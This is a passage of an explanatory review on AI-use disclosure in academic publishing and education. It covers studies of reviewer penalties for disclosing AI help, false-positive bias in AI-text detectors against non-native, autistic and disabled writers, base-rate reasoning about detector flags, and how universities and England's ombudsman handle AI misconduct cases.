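Concealment remains the better bet over ten papers, for which the same author would lose 150 by disclosing and expect to lose 60 by concealing. It becomes the worse bet only if one exposure leads editors to reopen her earlier papers, which would make e grow with every undisclosed paper.

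An institution can make disclosure the better choice by raising q. Schilke and Reimann suggest that the threat of exposure can motivate compliance if an organisation enforces its policy stringently with tools such as detectors. In the table, raising q from 10% to 30% is enough to make someone who would conceal AI use disclose it instead. But detectors also flag people who used no AI. *Style as a Confound* (2026) summarises studies in which detectors wrongly flagged non-native writers more often, but cautions that differences in topic and style may explain part of the gap. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found no such systematic bias in Czech.

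### Whether the penalty depends on who the writer is

The best-designed test of race and gender found no difference by either among human readers. In *Penalizing Transparency?*, Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 1,970 people read the same human-written health news article. They varied the author's race (Asian, Black or White) and gender (man, woman or non-binary) through a photo, name, pronouns and biography. Half of the versions stated that the author had used AI tools. Because each participant saw only one of the 18 versions, only 1.1% guessed the study's purpose.

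Participants rated the article's trustworthiness, comprehensiveness and quality, and how likely they were to share it, on seven-point scales. The AI disclosure lowered the ratings by less than 0.15 points, far less than in the Arizona experiments. The drop did not differ significantly by race or gender, but with about 109 readers per version and such a small average effect, a modest difference between groups could have gone undetected. About a fifth of participants misremembered whether the article included an AI disclosure.

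Cheong and colleagues also had two language models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, rate the same 18 versions, collecting 2,520 ratings. Both models rated the article lower when it included the line disclosing AI use, by 0.112 and 0.133 points. Without the line, GPT-4o-mini rated Black authors 0.137 points above Asian authors, and Qwen rated women 0.133 points above men. Those advantages largely disappeared when the author disclosed AI use. Both are small models from 2024, so these preferences may not carry over to current ones, but an institution that screens applications with AI would have to test for similar effects.

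In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had 1,026 engineers evaluate the same code, which another engineer had supposedly written with or without AI. The engineers rated the supposed AI user's competence 9% lower on average. The software-engineering site LeadDev reports that the drop was 6% for men and 13% for women, and 26% when men who did not use AI rated women who did. Gai told HR Reporter's *Competence penalty* that ratings of men did not really fall, and that engineers rated the quality of the work the same for men and women. Older workers' competence ratings also fell more than younger workers'.

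Both results can be right, because Cheong's readers were judging a stranger's article and had nothing at stake, while the engineers were judging someone's competence at a job in a male-dominated field. A reviewer deciding whether an unknown author is competent may be more like the engineers.

*AI generated identical résumés for a man and a woman* (Pringle, 2026) reports a third comparison, a study of 1,000 British adults by Zehra Chatoo, founder of the think tank Code For Good Now. Reviewers knew that AI had helped with the résumé, and they were 22% more likely to question the trustworthiness of "Emily Clarke" than of "James Clarke". As Pringle describes it, the study had no résumé without AI, so the gap could be ordinary bias against women rather than a harsher penalty for women's AI use.

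None of these experiments varied language background, the characteristic that matters most for journal rules. Bias is still plausible. According to Stanford HAI's *How Language Bias Persists in Scientific Publishing Despite AI Tools*, reviewers may link AI use to an author's country of origin and let that inference affect their view of the science. The commentary *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* points out that reviewers might hold AI use against an author, but might also wonder why an author with awkward English had not used it, so second-language authors can be at a disadvantage whether or not they use AI.

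The evidence that some authors disclose more often than others is much clearer. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues studied submissions to 13 American medical journals. Authors from Taiwan had the highest rate of declared use, at 7.2% compared with 2.7% overall. Half of all declarations gave language and editing as the reason.

### What reviewers do with a disclosure

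The strongest evidence against a penalty for disclosing language help comes from a study of AI reviewers. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (November 2026) took 150 submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference that now requires every author to include a statement on AI use. They changed only that statement, testing up to nine versions per paper, from no AI use to a paper written entirely by AI. Six AI reviewers, five of them language models from Anthropic and Google, produced 23,652 reviews.

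Declaring AI help with grammar and polishing, code, or research made no significant difference to any reviewer's rating. For these uses, the average differences from a "no AI" statement were between −0.07 and +0.13 on a ten-point scale, and the data make a penalty larger than 0.21 points unlikely. But every reviewer marked papers down, by 0.22 to 4.12 points, when the authors stated that AI had done all the work. Three of the six also marked down papers whose authors reported that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments. When Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference with a single AI reviewer, that disclosure led to the rejection of an extra 8 to 18 percentage points of the papers that would otherwise have been accepted.

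This is somewhat reassuring for authors who use AI only to polish prose. However, the team tested only one wording for each level of use, and the one for writing help firmly denied that AI had contributed to the ideas, code or analysis. They also ran the language models with little reasoning. Cheong's models, by contrast, penalised a vague line about "assistance", so precision may help an author, though human readers may not reward it. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, a study of 40 news readers, trust fell after detailed AI disclosures but not after one-line ones, which is a problem for journals that ask for tool versions and prompts.

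Akpinar and colleagues found that experts rated AI work higher when the AI use was disclosed. They gave 69 readers three versions of each abstract: the original, an AI edit of it, and one that an AI had written from the full paper. Some readers knew which version was which, and others had to guess. According to Leysen and colleagues, the readers who knew rated all three versions higher than the guessers did, and most often preferred the AI-edited one. But readers asked to guess how much AI went into a text are already suspicious. The result may show that disclosed work is rated higher than work read with suspicion, but it doesn't show that disclosed work is rated higher than work whose readers never think about AI.

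There is plenty of data on real peer review but little on disclosure itself. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine-learning conferences. In the ICLR data, human reviewers gave papers with detectable AI text an average score of 4.15, against 5.12 for other papers. Much of this gap could reflect the papers themselves, since AI-assisted papers were more common among the weaker submissions. In the more careful analysis, as summarised by Leysen and colleagues, papers with AI text got lower scores among weak papers but not among strong ones. The study also identified AI text by a statistical method rather than by disclosure, so reviewers might not have noticed it, or might have disliked the prose without knowing why.

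*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a randomised trial that simulated peer review of abstracts, suggests that a carefully edited AI abstract can do at least as well as a human one. It too leaves open how declaring AI use affects a real submission. As of November 2026, Leysen and colleagues knew of no study that had tested whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating. Journals have therefore made disclosure compulsory without knowing whether it puts authors at a disadvantage.

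### The case for voluntary disclosure

Four research ethicists who had supported mandatory disclosure changed their minds in 2025. Their paper, *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* (Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues, 2025), limits its argument to AI that revises existing text for grammar, style and readability, and addresses the usual reasons for disclosure one at a time.

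Hosseini and colleagues doubt that disclosure is needed to stop authors from taking credit for a machine's work, because AI is becoming part of the word processor and nobody acknowledges a word processor. A brief disclosure also gives readers little help in judging the text, since a sentence saying that ChatGPT improved the readability doesn't identify which passages it changed. A log detailed enough to do so would be a huge burden. The team also wrote that editors didn't need disclosure to apply their own policies, because no journal banned AI writing help. That has changed, since MHRA now forbids AI rewriting and *Wutaishan Research* refuses even polishing.

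Hosseini and colleagues' equity argument has held up better. Reviewers may infer from a statement about language help that the author is probably not a native speaker, which partly defeats the purpose of anonymous review. They propose disclosing such help through an optional checkbox in the submission system, which readers would see only after publication.

The main reply, which Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) make in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, is that disclosure disadvantages the person who discloses and benefits everyone else, so too few people will volunteer. They worry most about hiring committees, tenure boards and grant panels, which use past papers to predict what a researcher can do. If nobody can separate the person's contribution from the machine's, the papers become a less reliable guide, and committees may select skilled AI users over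 skilled researchers. They want disclosure to be mandatory, standardised and verifiable.

In the earlier calculation, a voluntary rule lowers e, because not disclosing no longer breaks a rule, but leaves d unchanged. Fewer people would then disclose, and those who did would stand out more. This is a serious objection where AI drafted the argument or ran the analysis. It is much weaker for language editing, because a committee choosing an ecologist learns little from knowing who corrected her grammar.

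The reply also depends on disclosure being verifiable, and Castellacci and colleagues acknowledge that detection is difficult. If nobody can verify disclosure under a mandatory rule, people will stay silent about as often as under a voluntary one, but they will now be breaking a rule. For language help, then, Hosseini and colleagues have the better argument. Aldawsari (2026), in *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, takes a middle position in which disclosure depends on the risk of each use, so minor language help is not covered by the same yes-or-no statement as AI that shapes the interpretation of data.

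The most useful part of the checkbox proposal may be its timing, which could also work if disclosure were mandatory. A journal could require every author to disclose but withhold the statement from reviewers until after acceptance. Readers would get the information, and the author would avoid most of the risk during review. However, reviewers could not give AI-drafted passages a closer look, which is a real loss when AI drafted the text but a small one when it only polished it.

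### Protecting people who disclose

Li (2026), in *AI Disclosure Without Protection*, would keep disclosure statements visible and set rules for reviewers. Li compared 15 policy documents from 10 publishers, conferences and ethics bodies, including Elsevier, Springer Nature and ICLR. Nine of the ten require some form of disclosure, and the tenth prohibits AI-generated text. Only Wiley promises authors that AI use in developing a manuscript "is not grounds for rejection", but it does so in its author guidelines, which reviewers may never see. None of the ten tells reviewers how to interpret a disclosure or gives authors a way to appeal if they think one counted against them.

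Li proposes four safeguards:

- Reviewer guidelines should state that disclosed AI use is not in itself a reason to reject a paper or lower its score.
- They should tell reviewers to read a disclosure as a sign of the author's honesty, and to judge the work on its merits.
- They should distinguish between kinds of use, but at every level a reviewer who marks a paper down should have to name a specific problem with the work.
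- Existing complaints procedures should cover disputes over disclosed AI use.

The first two measures take little effort, and a journal that demands a statement has little excuse for not adopting them. But a reviewer who dislikes AI can always find some other fault. Requiring reviewers to name a problem helps, because an editor can check whether it exists. The complaints channel would help fewer people, since an author who sees only a low score and some general criticism cannot show that the disclosure caused either.

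Li also wants the protection to cover AI-generated content, which will be harder to accept for editors who believe that wording is part of the thinking. Protecting language help raises no such conflict. A journal could test whether its safeguards work by showing the AI statement to a random half of its reviewers and comparing the scores.

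## How detectors and readers assign suspicion

Suspicion of undisclosed AI use comes from human readers and from detectors, which are programs that estimate whether an AI wrote a text. Both usually have only the finished text, so they rely on features that are common in AI writing.

### From text to score to flag

Many detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model processes text in small units called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. A detector runs an essay through such a model and looks up the probability of each token the writer actually chose. If the text has N tokens, and P(dᵢ | d₁, …, dᵢ₋₁) is the probability of token number i given all the tokens before it, then

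perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × Σ log P(dᵢ | d₁, …, dᵢ₋₁) ]

The quantity inside the brackets is the text's entropy, its average surprise per token. If a model gives the four tokens of a short sentence the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is about 2.8. If the writer misspells the last word and its probability drops to 0.01, the perplexity rises to about 6.3. AI text usually has low perplexity because AI models mostly choose tokens they rate as probable.

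The simplest detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI. Smirnov's *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) explains that a sound test would compare the probability that an AI would write a text with the probability that a human would. A perplexity score estimates only the first probability, so it also flags humans who write predictably. Some newer methods partly account for the second. Binoculars, for example, compares the probabilities that two language models give to the same text.

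Other detectors are classifiers, models trained on texts labelled "human" or "AI" to tell the two apart. A classifier can pick up any difference between the two sets, including accidental ones. *Different Time, Different Language* describes one trained on Czech texts that did suspiciously well on essays by native-speaking schoolchildren. The essays contained a rare kind of space character, and when the researchers replaced it with an ordinary space, accuracy on those essays fell from 71.6% to 42.4%. A cruder classifier, trained mostly on news and magazines, wrongly flagged 80% of thesis abstracts that students had written before ChatGPT existed.

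Classifiers also go out of date. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, trained detectors on essays from individual OpenAI models and from all the models together. Detectors trained on GPT-4 or closely related models generally performed poorly on GPT-5 essays, and only the detector trained on all the models worked on essays from every one.

Every detector produces a score, often between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a text is flagged. A higher threshold produces fewer false flags but misses more AI text, sometimes most of it. In Smirnov's test, Binoculars caught 16% of the AI texts, while a trained classifier with the same false positive rate caught 97%.

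A detector's false positive rate, the share of human texts it wrongly flags, also depends on whose texts the developer measured it on. Smirnov set a detector's threshold to misflag 1% of a reference collection of human writing, but at that setting it misflagged 40% of formal essays by native speakers. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) cites an audit by Jabarian and Imas of four detectors on 1,992 passages. Openly available detectors misclassified up to 78% of the human passages as AI. When the auditors capped false positives at 0.5%, only one commercial detector could still detect AI text.

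Even if a vendor's claimed 1% error rate is accurate for its own test set, the rate may be much higher for a particular group of students.

### What second-language writing does to perplexity

Writing in a second language affects perplexity in two opposite ways. A limited vocabulary lowers it, because the writer relies on common words in common patterns, which a language model predicts easily. Grammar and spelling errors raise it, because the model gives a misspelt word or a wrong ending a low probability.

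Whether learners or native speakers write more predictable text depends on the language and on the learners' proficiency. *Different Time, Different Language* found that English essays by Chinese students had an average entropy of 2.50, compared with 2.99 for those by American pupils (perplexities of about 12 and 20). In Czech the order was reversed, with learners averaging 3.48 and native-speaking children 3.19 (about 32 and 24). The researchers attribute this to Czech word endings, which give learners many more chances to make mistakes. They also found that Czech learners' essays became more predictable as the learners became more proficient.

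If this is right, perplexity-based suspicion falls unevenly on people who learned English later in life, and probably most heavily on careful writers who have corrected their errors but still keep to familiar words. Smirnov tested part of this and found that light grammar correction raised a non-native essay's detector score by 0.15 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times as much as it raised the score of an already fluent text. An increase of that size would be enough to flag an essay that was just below the threshold.

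### The 2023 finding and the tests that followed

The worry about bias against non-native writers comes mainly from one experiment. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors misclassified 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and 5.1% of the American ones as AI-generated. All seven misclassified the same 19.8% of the TOEFL essays, which had unusually low perplexity.

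The two groups, Chinese university applicants and American 13-year-olds, differed in age, essay topics, and what they had learned an essay should look like, as well as in first language. A fairer comparison would have given native speakers the TOEFL task. The second half of the experiment partly answers this objection. It appears in Liang (2026), *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, the dissertation that reprints the study. When the team had ChatGPT simplify the word choices in the American essays "as if written by a non-native speaker", perplexity fell and false flags rose. When ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, false flags fell. ChatGPT edited both sets of essays, so its involvement can't explain why the flags moved in opposite directions, but the vocabulary changes probably can.

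Detectors were crude at the time. *AI for scientific integrity* reports that OpenAI withdrew its own in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. It is now more useful to ask how much of the gap remains.

*Different Time, Different Language*, which found no systematic bias in Czech, tested three kinds of detector, including a commercial one, Plagramme. Plagramme misflagged 2% of the learners' essays and 1% of the native-speaking children's, a difference that could easily be chance. When run on the original English essays from 2023, it misflagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. That is much lower than the earlier 61.3%, but still about one honest applicant in four. Perplexity had almost no relation to Plagramme's scores on these essays, so something else about them caused the errors, and the researchers don't know what. Developers may also have tuned their products to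 the TOEFL essays, which are now a well-known dataset.

Larger tests find a smaller but persistent gap. In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on student essays and looked for differences by gender, race, economic status and whether the student was still learning English. According to their employer, the security company Pindrop, most of the detectors flagged English learners' essays more often than native speakers'. The effect was usually small, and no detector was consistently fair or unfair across all four characteristics.

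Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) got a similar result in *BAID*, using four openly available detectors and several thousand American school essays. All three work for the company that makes Grammarly. The false positive rates given here come from the paper's recall figures, which apparently show the share of human essays that each detector recognised as human. All four detectors misflagged English learners' essays more often than other students' essays, by 2 to 8 percentage points. Error rates were high even for students who were not learning English, ranging from 15% of essays with the best detector to 77% with the worst.

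Hao thinks the 2023 result has had too much influence. It came from a small dataset, and Hao's colleagues later found, using a much larger one, that carefully built detectors need not be biased against non-native writers. Hao works for ETS, which runs the TOEFL and the GRE, a test for graduate applicants. ETS knows the essay questions in advance, supervises the writing, and can train its detectors on a huge number of genuine answers by non-native speakers. Its detectors may well be fair under those conditions. A lecturer who pastes coursework into an online detector has none of these advantages, and Hao accepts that detection in open settings remains unsolved.

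Smirnov argues that detectors are biased against native speakers who write formally, not against non-native writers. In that study, detectors separated exam scripts by English learners from AI text quite easily. But at its default setting, Smirnov's own detector misflagged 70% of the formal native speakers' essays and a third of a sample of *New York Times* journalism. Smirnov argues that training can't remove these false flags, because the predictability that triggers them is also the only signal that helps a detector recognise AI models it has never seen. None of the remedies in the paper removed the false flags without damaging that ability.

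Both accounts can be true. Learners' errors make their prose look human, so an exam script full of mistakes is less likely to raise suspicion than a tidy essay in simple, formal English, which many second-language students are trying hard to write.

### Professional editing moves the score in both directions

Researchers writing in a second language often pay for editing, and *Style as a Confound* measures how that editing affects detector scores. The study compares 135,389 documents, most of them academic papers or application essays, with versions corrected by a native-speaking editor. Topic and authorship stay the same, so only the editing can explain a change in the score. The documents date from 2018 to 2025, and the researchers calculated basic error rates from those written before ChatGPT, when any flag was almost certainly false.

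Across 13 detectors, false positive rates on these human texts ranged from 0% to 100%. Binoculars flagged almost none of the texts, and four detectors based on simple token statistics flagged almost all of them. The rates were this extreme partly because the researchers converted every detector's output to a common scale and applied the same threshold of 0.5. Tuning the threshold for each detector would produce less extreme rates.

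The comparison before and after editing is more reliable because the same threshold was applied to both versions. Editing cut the MAGE classifier's false positive rate by more than half. It raised the rate for Fast-DetectGPT, which uses language-model probabilities, from about 25% to just over 30%. Larger edits tended to move the scores further, although the effect was modest for most detectors.

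An author who pays for editing can't know whether it will lower or raise suspicion of AI use, because that depends on which detector the journal uses.

One of the three authors works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the documents and has a commercial interest in showing that editing confuses detectors. The study has no native-speaking comparison group, so it can't show whether manuscripts by non-native speakers fare worse than others. It also left out commercial detectors, the kind that universities and publishers mostly buy.

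### Autistic and disabled writers

Several autistic students and academics have said publicly that people or detectors mistook their writing for a machine's. Chambers and Kelley (2026) first tested this systematically in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*. They collected about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from forums for autistic people and the rest from general forums with a similar personal style, and ran them through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others as AI-generated. When they cut every post to 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%.

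With that many posts, the difference is unlikely to be chance, but it is hard to know what it means for students. The researchers inferred who was autistic from the forum they posted in, though some people there are parents or friends of autistic people. Some of the later posts may be AI-written. The detector was built to recognise GPT-2, a model several generations older than ChatGPT, and nobody knows whether current detectors make the same errors. Reddit posts are also very different from essays. Low perplexity doesn't explain the difference, since posts from the autism forums were, if anything, slightly less predictable.

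The Grammarly researchers' school essays gave mixed results for disability more broadly. Three of the four detectors misflagged disabled students more often than other students, two of them by 1 to 3 percentage points and the other by 18. The fourth misflagged disabled students less often, by 11 points. The dataset has a single yes-or-no label for disability, which puts a dyslexic student and a wheelchair user in the same group.

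The table collects the false positive rates for the groups discussed so far.

| Study | Detector and texts | Group at issue | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang | Seven detectors, 2023, English essays | 61.3% (Chinese TOEFL candidates) | 5.1% (US eighth-graders) |
| *Different Time, Different Language* | Plagramme, same English essays | 23.1% (Chinese TOEFL candidates) | 0% (US eighth-graders) |
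| *Different Time, Different Language* | Plagramme, Czech essays | 2% (learners of Czech) | 1% (native-speaking children) |
| Basu and colleagues | Desklib, the most accurate of four, US school essays | 23% (English learners) | 15% (other students) |
| Basu and colleagues | Desklib, US school essays | 19% (disabled students) | 16% (other students) |
| Chambers and Kelley | OpenAI's 2019 detector, Reddit posts | 1.9% (autism forums) | 1.5% (general forums) |

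### The problem moves to AI-edited text

In the 2023 experiment, TOEFL candidates could lower their risk of a false flag by using ChatGPT to improve the vocabulary in their essays. This would now be a bad strategy, because the leading commercial detectors have become good at identifying AI-polished text as well as at not flagging human prose.

The clearest evidence comes from a University of Notre Dame study, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, about half from 2013–2015 and half from 2023–2025. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 older abstracts, though with that sample the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1%. The researchers then had Google's Gemini 3 Flash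 refine each abstract and ran the detectors again.

| Abstracts flagged | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Human originals, 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% |
| Same abstracts after AI refinement | 64% | 38% |
| Published originals, 2023–2025 | 15% | 9% |
| Same abstracts after AI refinement | 80% | 49% |

On the recent abstracts, raising Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered the share of refined text it flagged only from 85% to 80%. When Gemini wrote new abstracts from the articles, Pangram flagged about 97% of them and GPTZero about 85%. Pangram therefore distinguishes refined abstracts from AI-written ones only weakly, although the two involve very different amounts of human work.

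The "refinement" prompt here asked the model to improve the prose, make it sound more human, and change at least something, which is more than proofreading. Evidence on pure proofreading is mixed. Liang's dissertation also describes a method for estimating how much AI text a large collection of papers contains. Having an AI proofread abstracts raised that estimate by only about 1%, while having it restructure them raised the estimate to around 50%. But that method can't judge a single paper, and Smirnov's detectors did react to grammar correction alone. The studies agree that rewriting whole sentences, the help second-language authors most need, is detectable.

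Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025), in *Response to "ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection"*, summarise their team's comparison of letters to a dermatology journal by American authors and by authors from three Asian countries. Detectors classed 97% to 100% of the letters as human before ChatGPT polished them for readability, according to Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*. After polishing, detectors flagged 75% to 85% of them, whatever the author's language background. Du and Koga object that an American address is a poor sign of native English, since many researchers at American institutions grew up elsewhere. This is a fair criticism of the comparison between groups, but it hardly affects the rise in flagged letters after polishing.

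A modern detector can treat comparable texts by native and non-native writers the same way and still flag non-native writers far more often, because they have more reason to polish their writing with AI. Consistent with this, Shue and colleagues found that the Asian authors' original letters from 2024 were more likely to be flagged than those from 2020, most likely because more of the authors were using AI.

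Whether such a flag is an error depends on the rule. Students at Columbia Law School may by default use AI to improve phrasing, so a detector that flags the result correctly detects AI but wrongly suggests misconduct. Vendors can count this flag as correct in their accuracy figures because AI was used. Hao writes that no generally applicable method can reliably identify text of mixed human and AI origin, and a detector's single score can't separate help that the rule allows from help that it forbids.

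AI translation, which the same law school forbids, may be harder to detect. Kirichenko cites a study of Russian texts in which detection was 99% accurate for freely generated text but 62% accurate for machine translations. The translations came from systems available by 2024, and results may differ for newer ones.

Flag rates also vary by academic field. Among the recent Notre Dame abstracts that nobody had deliberately refined, Pangram flagged 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. Some of those writers may have used AI. But across all the recent abstracts, long words and academic vocabulary were associated with higher scores, and numbers and symbols with lower ones, so a theologian's own writing may score closer to the threshold than a chemist's.

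Deliberate evasion often succeeds, which leaves flags to fall disproportionately on people who weren't trying to hide anything.

### What a flag is worth

Even a small difference in false positive rates greatly affects how much anyone should trust a flag, as an example with invented but plausible rates shows.

Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through an AI detector, 8,000 by native speakers of English and 2,000 by non-native speakers. In both groups, 20% of the essays break the rules by using AI, and the detector catches 85% of those. It wrongly flags 1% of the other essays by native speakers and 4% of the other essays by non-native speakers.

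| | Native writers | Non-native writers |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Essays that broke the rule | 1,600 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged (85%) | 1,360 | 340 |
| Honest essays | 6,400 | 1,600 |
| Wrongly flagged (1% and 4%) | 64 | 64 |
| All flagged essays | 1,424 | 404 |
| Share of flags that are false | 4.5% | 15.8% |

Each group has 64 falsely flagged essays, although one group is four times the size of the other. About one in 22 flags on native speakers' essays is wrong, compared with about one in six on non-native speakers' essays. An administrator who looks only at the totals sees that 128 of 1,828 flags are false, or 7%, and may think that tolerable.

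In general, if a share p of writers broke the rule, the detector catches a share s of them, and its false positive rate is f, then

share of flags that are false = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + s × p]

Under this formula, the fewer students break the rule, the larger the share of flags that are false. If only 5% of the essays broke the rule instead of 20%, with everything else unchanged, 18% of the flags on native speakers and 47% of those on non-native speakers would be false.

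The risk of a false flag also accumulates over many essays. Over 30 essays, an honest student with a 1% chance of a false flag each time has a 26% chance of at least one, and a student with a 4% chance has a 71% chance. These figures assume that each essay is independent, but people keep their style from one essay to the next, so in practice some honest students will collect several false flags and many will never get one. A university that treats repeated flags as a sign of repeated cheating would misjudge the honest students who have several.

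Running a second detector is a weaker check than it looks, because both detectors may react to the same predictable wording. In 2023, seven detectors unanimously flagged about a fifth of the human-written TOEFL essays as AI-generated, and Smirnov found that eight detectors shared a common pattern in their scores.

A stricter threshold would cut false flags for both native and non-native speakers but let more AI-written essays through. A university could also set a separate threshold for non-native speakers, but it would then have to record every student's first language and hold students to different standards of evidence.

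### Human readers

Human readers are not obviously better than detectors. Their accuracy varies widely and seems to depend on how much AI text they have handled. Kirichenko's literature review includes a study in which five people who often used AI for writing misjudged only one of 300 articles. In a Japanese survey that Kirichenko also cites, participants recognised human writing as human only 31.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

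The five frequent users read whole articles and pooled their judgments, which few teachers or editors can do. Technical knowledge of AI doesn't seem to be a substitute for using it often, given how unreliable the machine-learning experts in the abstracts experiment were. Their confidence is also a worry, because readers who are confident in a wrong guess are more likely to accuse the writer.

The best evidence on bias is mildly encouraging. Stowe and colleagues tested detection software and also had people judge student essays. The judges were generally poor at spotting AI text, but they showed no significant bias by gender, race, economic status or English-learner status. Judges in such studies normally see only the text, however, while a teacher knows the student's name, has heard them speak, and remembers their last essay. That knowledge can protect a student whose style is familiar, but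 it can also count against one whose English has suddenly improved, whether through AI, a tutor or a year of hard work.

Outside experiments, accusations seem to fall unevenly. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said they had been falsely accused of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers reported this at twice the rate of white and Latino teenagers. These are the teenagers' own accounts, so some may have used AI, and the figures do not show whether the accusations began with a teacher's instinct or a detector's score. Chambers and Kelley also mention a professor who was accused of using AI in ordinary emails, attributed the accusation to being autistic, and described the experience as common among autistic people.

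## How universities turn suspicion into a finding

A detector's score or a teacher's hunch has no official effect until a university turns it into a finding of misconduct. Usually a teacher reports the suspicion, staff gather evidence, an officer or panel decides, and the student may appeal. In England and Wales, a student who loses the appeal can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for higher education. The OIA's *Casework note* on AI complaints sets out how such a case should run.

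### Who has to prove what

Formally, the university carries the burden of proof, and the OIA tells universities that the student doesn't have to disprove the charge. The usual standard is the balance of probabilities, which American universities call a preponderance of the evidence. It requires that misconduct be more likely than not.

A detector flag can easily meet that standard. In the previous section's worked example, about five in six flags on non-native speakers' essays were correct. A panel with no other evidence could find all of these flagged students guilty and still meet the standard, although about one in six had done nothing wrong.

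In practice, much of the burden of proof also passes to the student, because nobody can check a detector's score. A panel can check a plagiarism report against the copied source, but, as Chambers and Kelley note, an AI detector identifies no source. A student who disputes the score has to show how they wrote the essay, which is much easier with saved drafts and an adviser who knows the procedure.

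### Suspicion and report

Many cases start with Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker universities already used when it added an AI detector. Universities often tell staff not to rely on the score alone. That is the University of Melbourne's official position, but its student union, UMSU, interviewed tutors and found signs of a widening gap between policy and practice. At this stage nobody has to prove anything. The student doesn't yet know they are under suspicion, and will later depend on whatever notes and drafts they happened to keep.

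The reporting stage is meant to screen suspicions before any investigation. Under Adelaide University's *Academic Misconduct Procedure*, staff submit a concern with as much evidence as they can provide. An officer with no conflict of interest then has five working days to examine it and decide whether it warrants an investigation.

Australian Catholic University (ACU) seems to have filtered out very few suspicions before accusing students. Bergin (2025) reported for ABC News that ACU accused about 6,000 students of misconduct in 2024. According to NDTV's *Australian university caught using AI to wrongly accuse students of cheating*, 90% of the cases concerned AI, and ACU's evidence was a single detector report. Students learned of the charge at the end of the semester and had little time to prove their innocence.

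Y94's *University wrongly accused students of AI cheating using flawed AI detection software* (2025) reports that Madeleine, a final-year nursing student at ACU, was applying for graduate jobs when the university emailed her about suspected AI cheating. Her transcript was marked "results withheld" during the six-month investigation. The deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, called the published figures "substantially overstated" but said the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigating. In those cases the investigation found too little evidence to support the referral, though this doesn't prove that the student wrote every word. ACU stopped using the detector in March 2025.

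The OIA expects universities to tell students in writing which rule they may have broken and why staff think so, and to share all the evidence, including detector reports, before any meeting. A student needs enough notice to find old files and an adviser, for example from the students' union.

### What counts as evidence

The OIA advises panels to weigh a detector's report against other evidence. Panels can ask for notes and drafts, check the file's metadata, compare the essay with the student's earlier work, or hold a viva (an oral examination on the content). The OIA also asks them to consider whether their assumptions about AI use are biased against the writing style of disabled students or students writing in a second language.

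In July 2025 the OIA published summaries of several complaints in which universities had handled this evidence badly. The summaries are teaching examples, so they can't show how often such mistakes happen.

One complaint came from an international student whose coursework Turnitin had flagged. The university held a viva without first showing the student any of the evidence, decided that the student didn't understand the work well enough, and gave the coursework zero. The student replied that a long time had passed since submission. They had used Grammarly, but thought the rules allowed it because English wasn't their first language. The OIA upheld the complaint because the examiners had asked about the subject but not about how the student had done the work, and because a viva alone was not enough to decide the case.

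In another case, the panel recorded that an international student had admitted in the viva to using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the transcript showed that the student had described looking up synonyms on Google. The panel never asked for drafts, although the university's procedure required it to, and didn't consider whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers. The OIA told the university to reconsider the AI charge, but let a separate finding of collusion stand because another person had given more help than the proofreading policy allowed. Second-language students who get help from a person instead of AI can therefore still break a rule.

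Good records don't always help. A postgraduate whose essay contained false references said they had recorded the sources wrongly, and produced the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The university gave great weight to the false references and failed the student on the module. False references are better evidence than a detector score because anyone can check them, but they can also result from careless note-taking. The OIA was concerned that the university hadn't explained why the drafts failed to persuade it, and the university agreed to start again.

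The clearest reversal involved an autistic student who also had anxiety and depression and had recently lost someone close. The student told the university that they couldn't attend a disciplinary panel and sent an account of their planning and notes instead. The panel compared the essay with the student's other work, without sharing all of that work, and gave the essay zero. The software that flagged this essay had also flagged an earlier one, and the university had accepted that the earlier essay involved no AI. According to the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* summary, the OIA upheld the student's complaint, and the university then reconsidered and found no misconduct.

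### Newby v. Adelphi University

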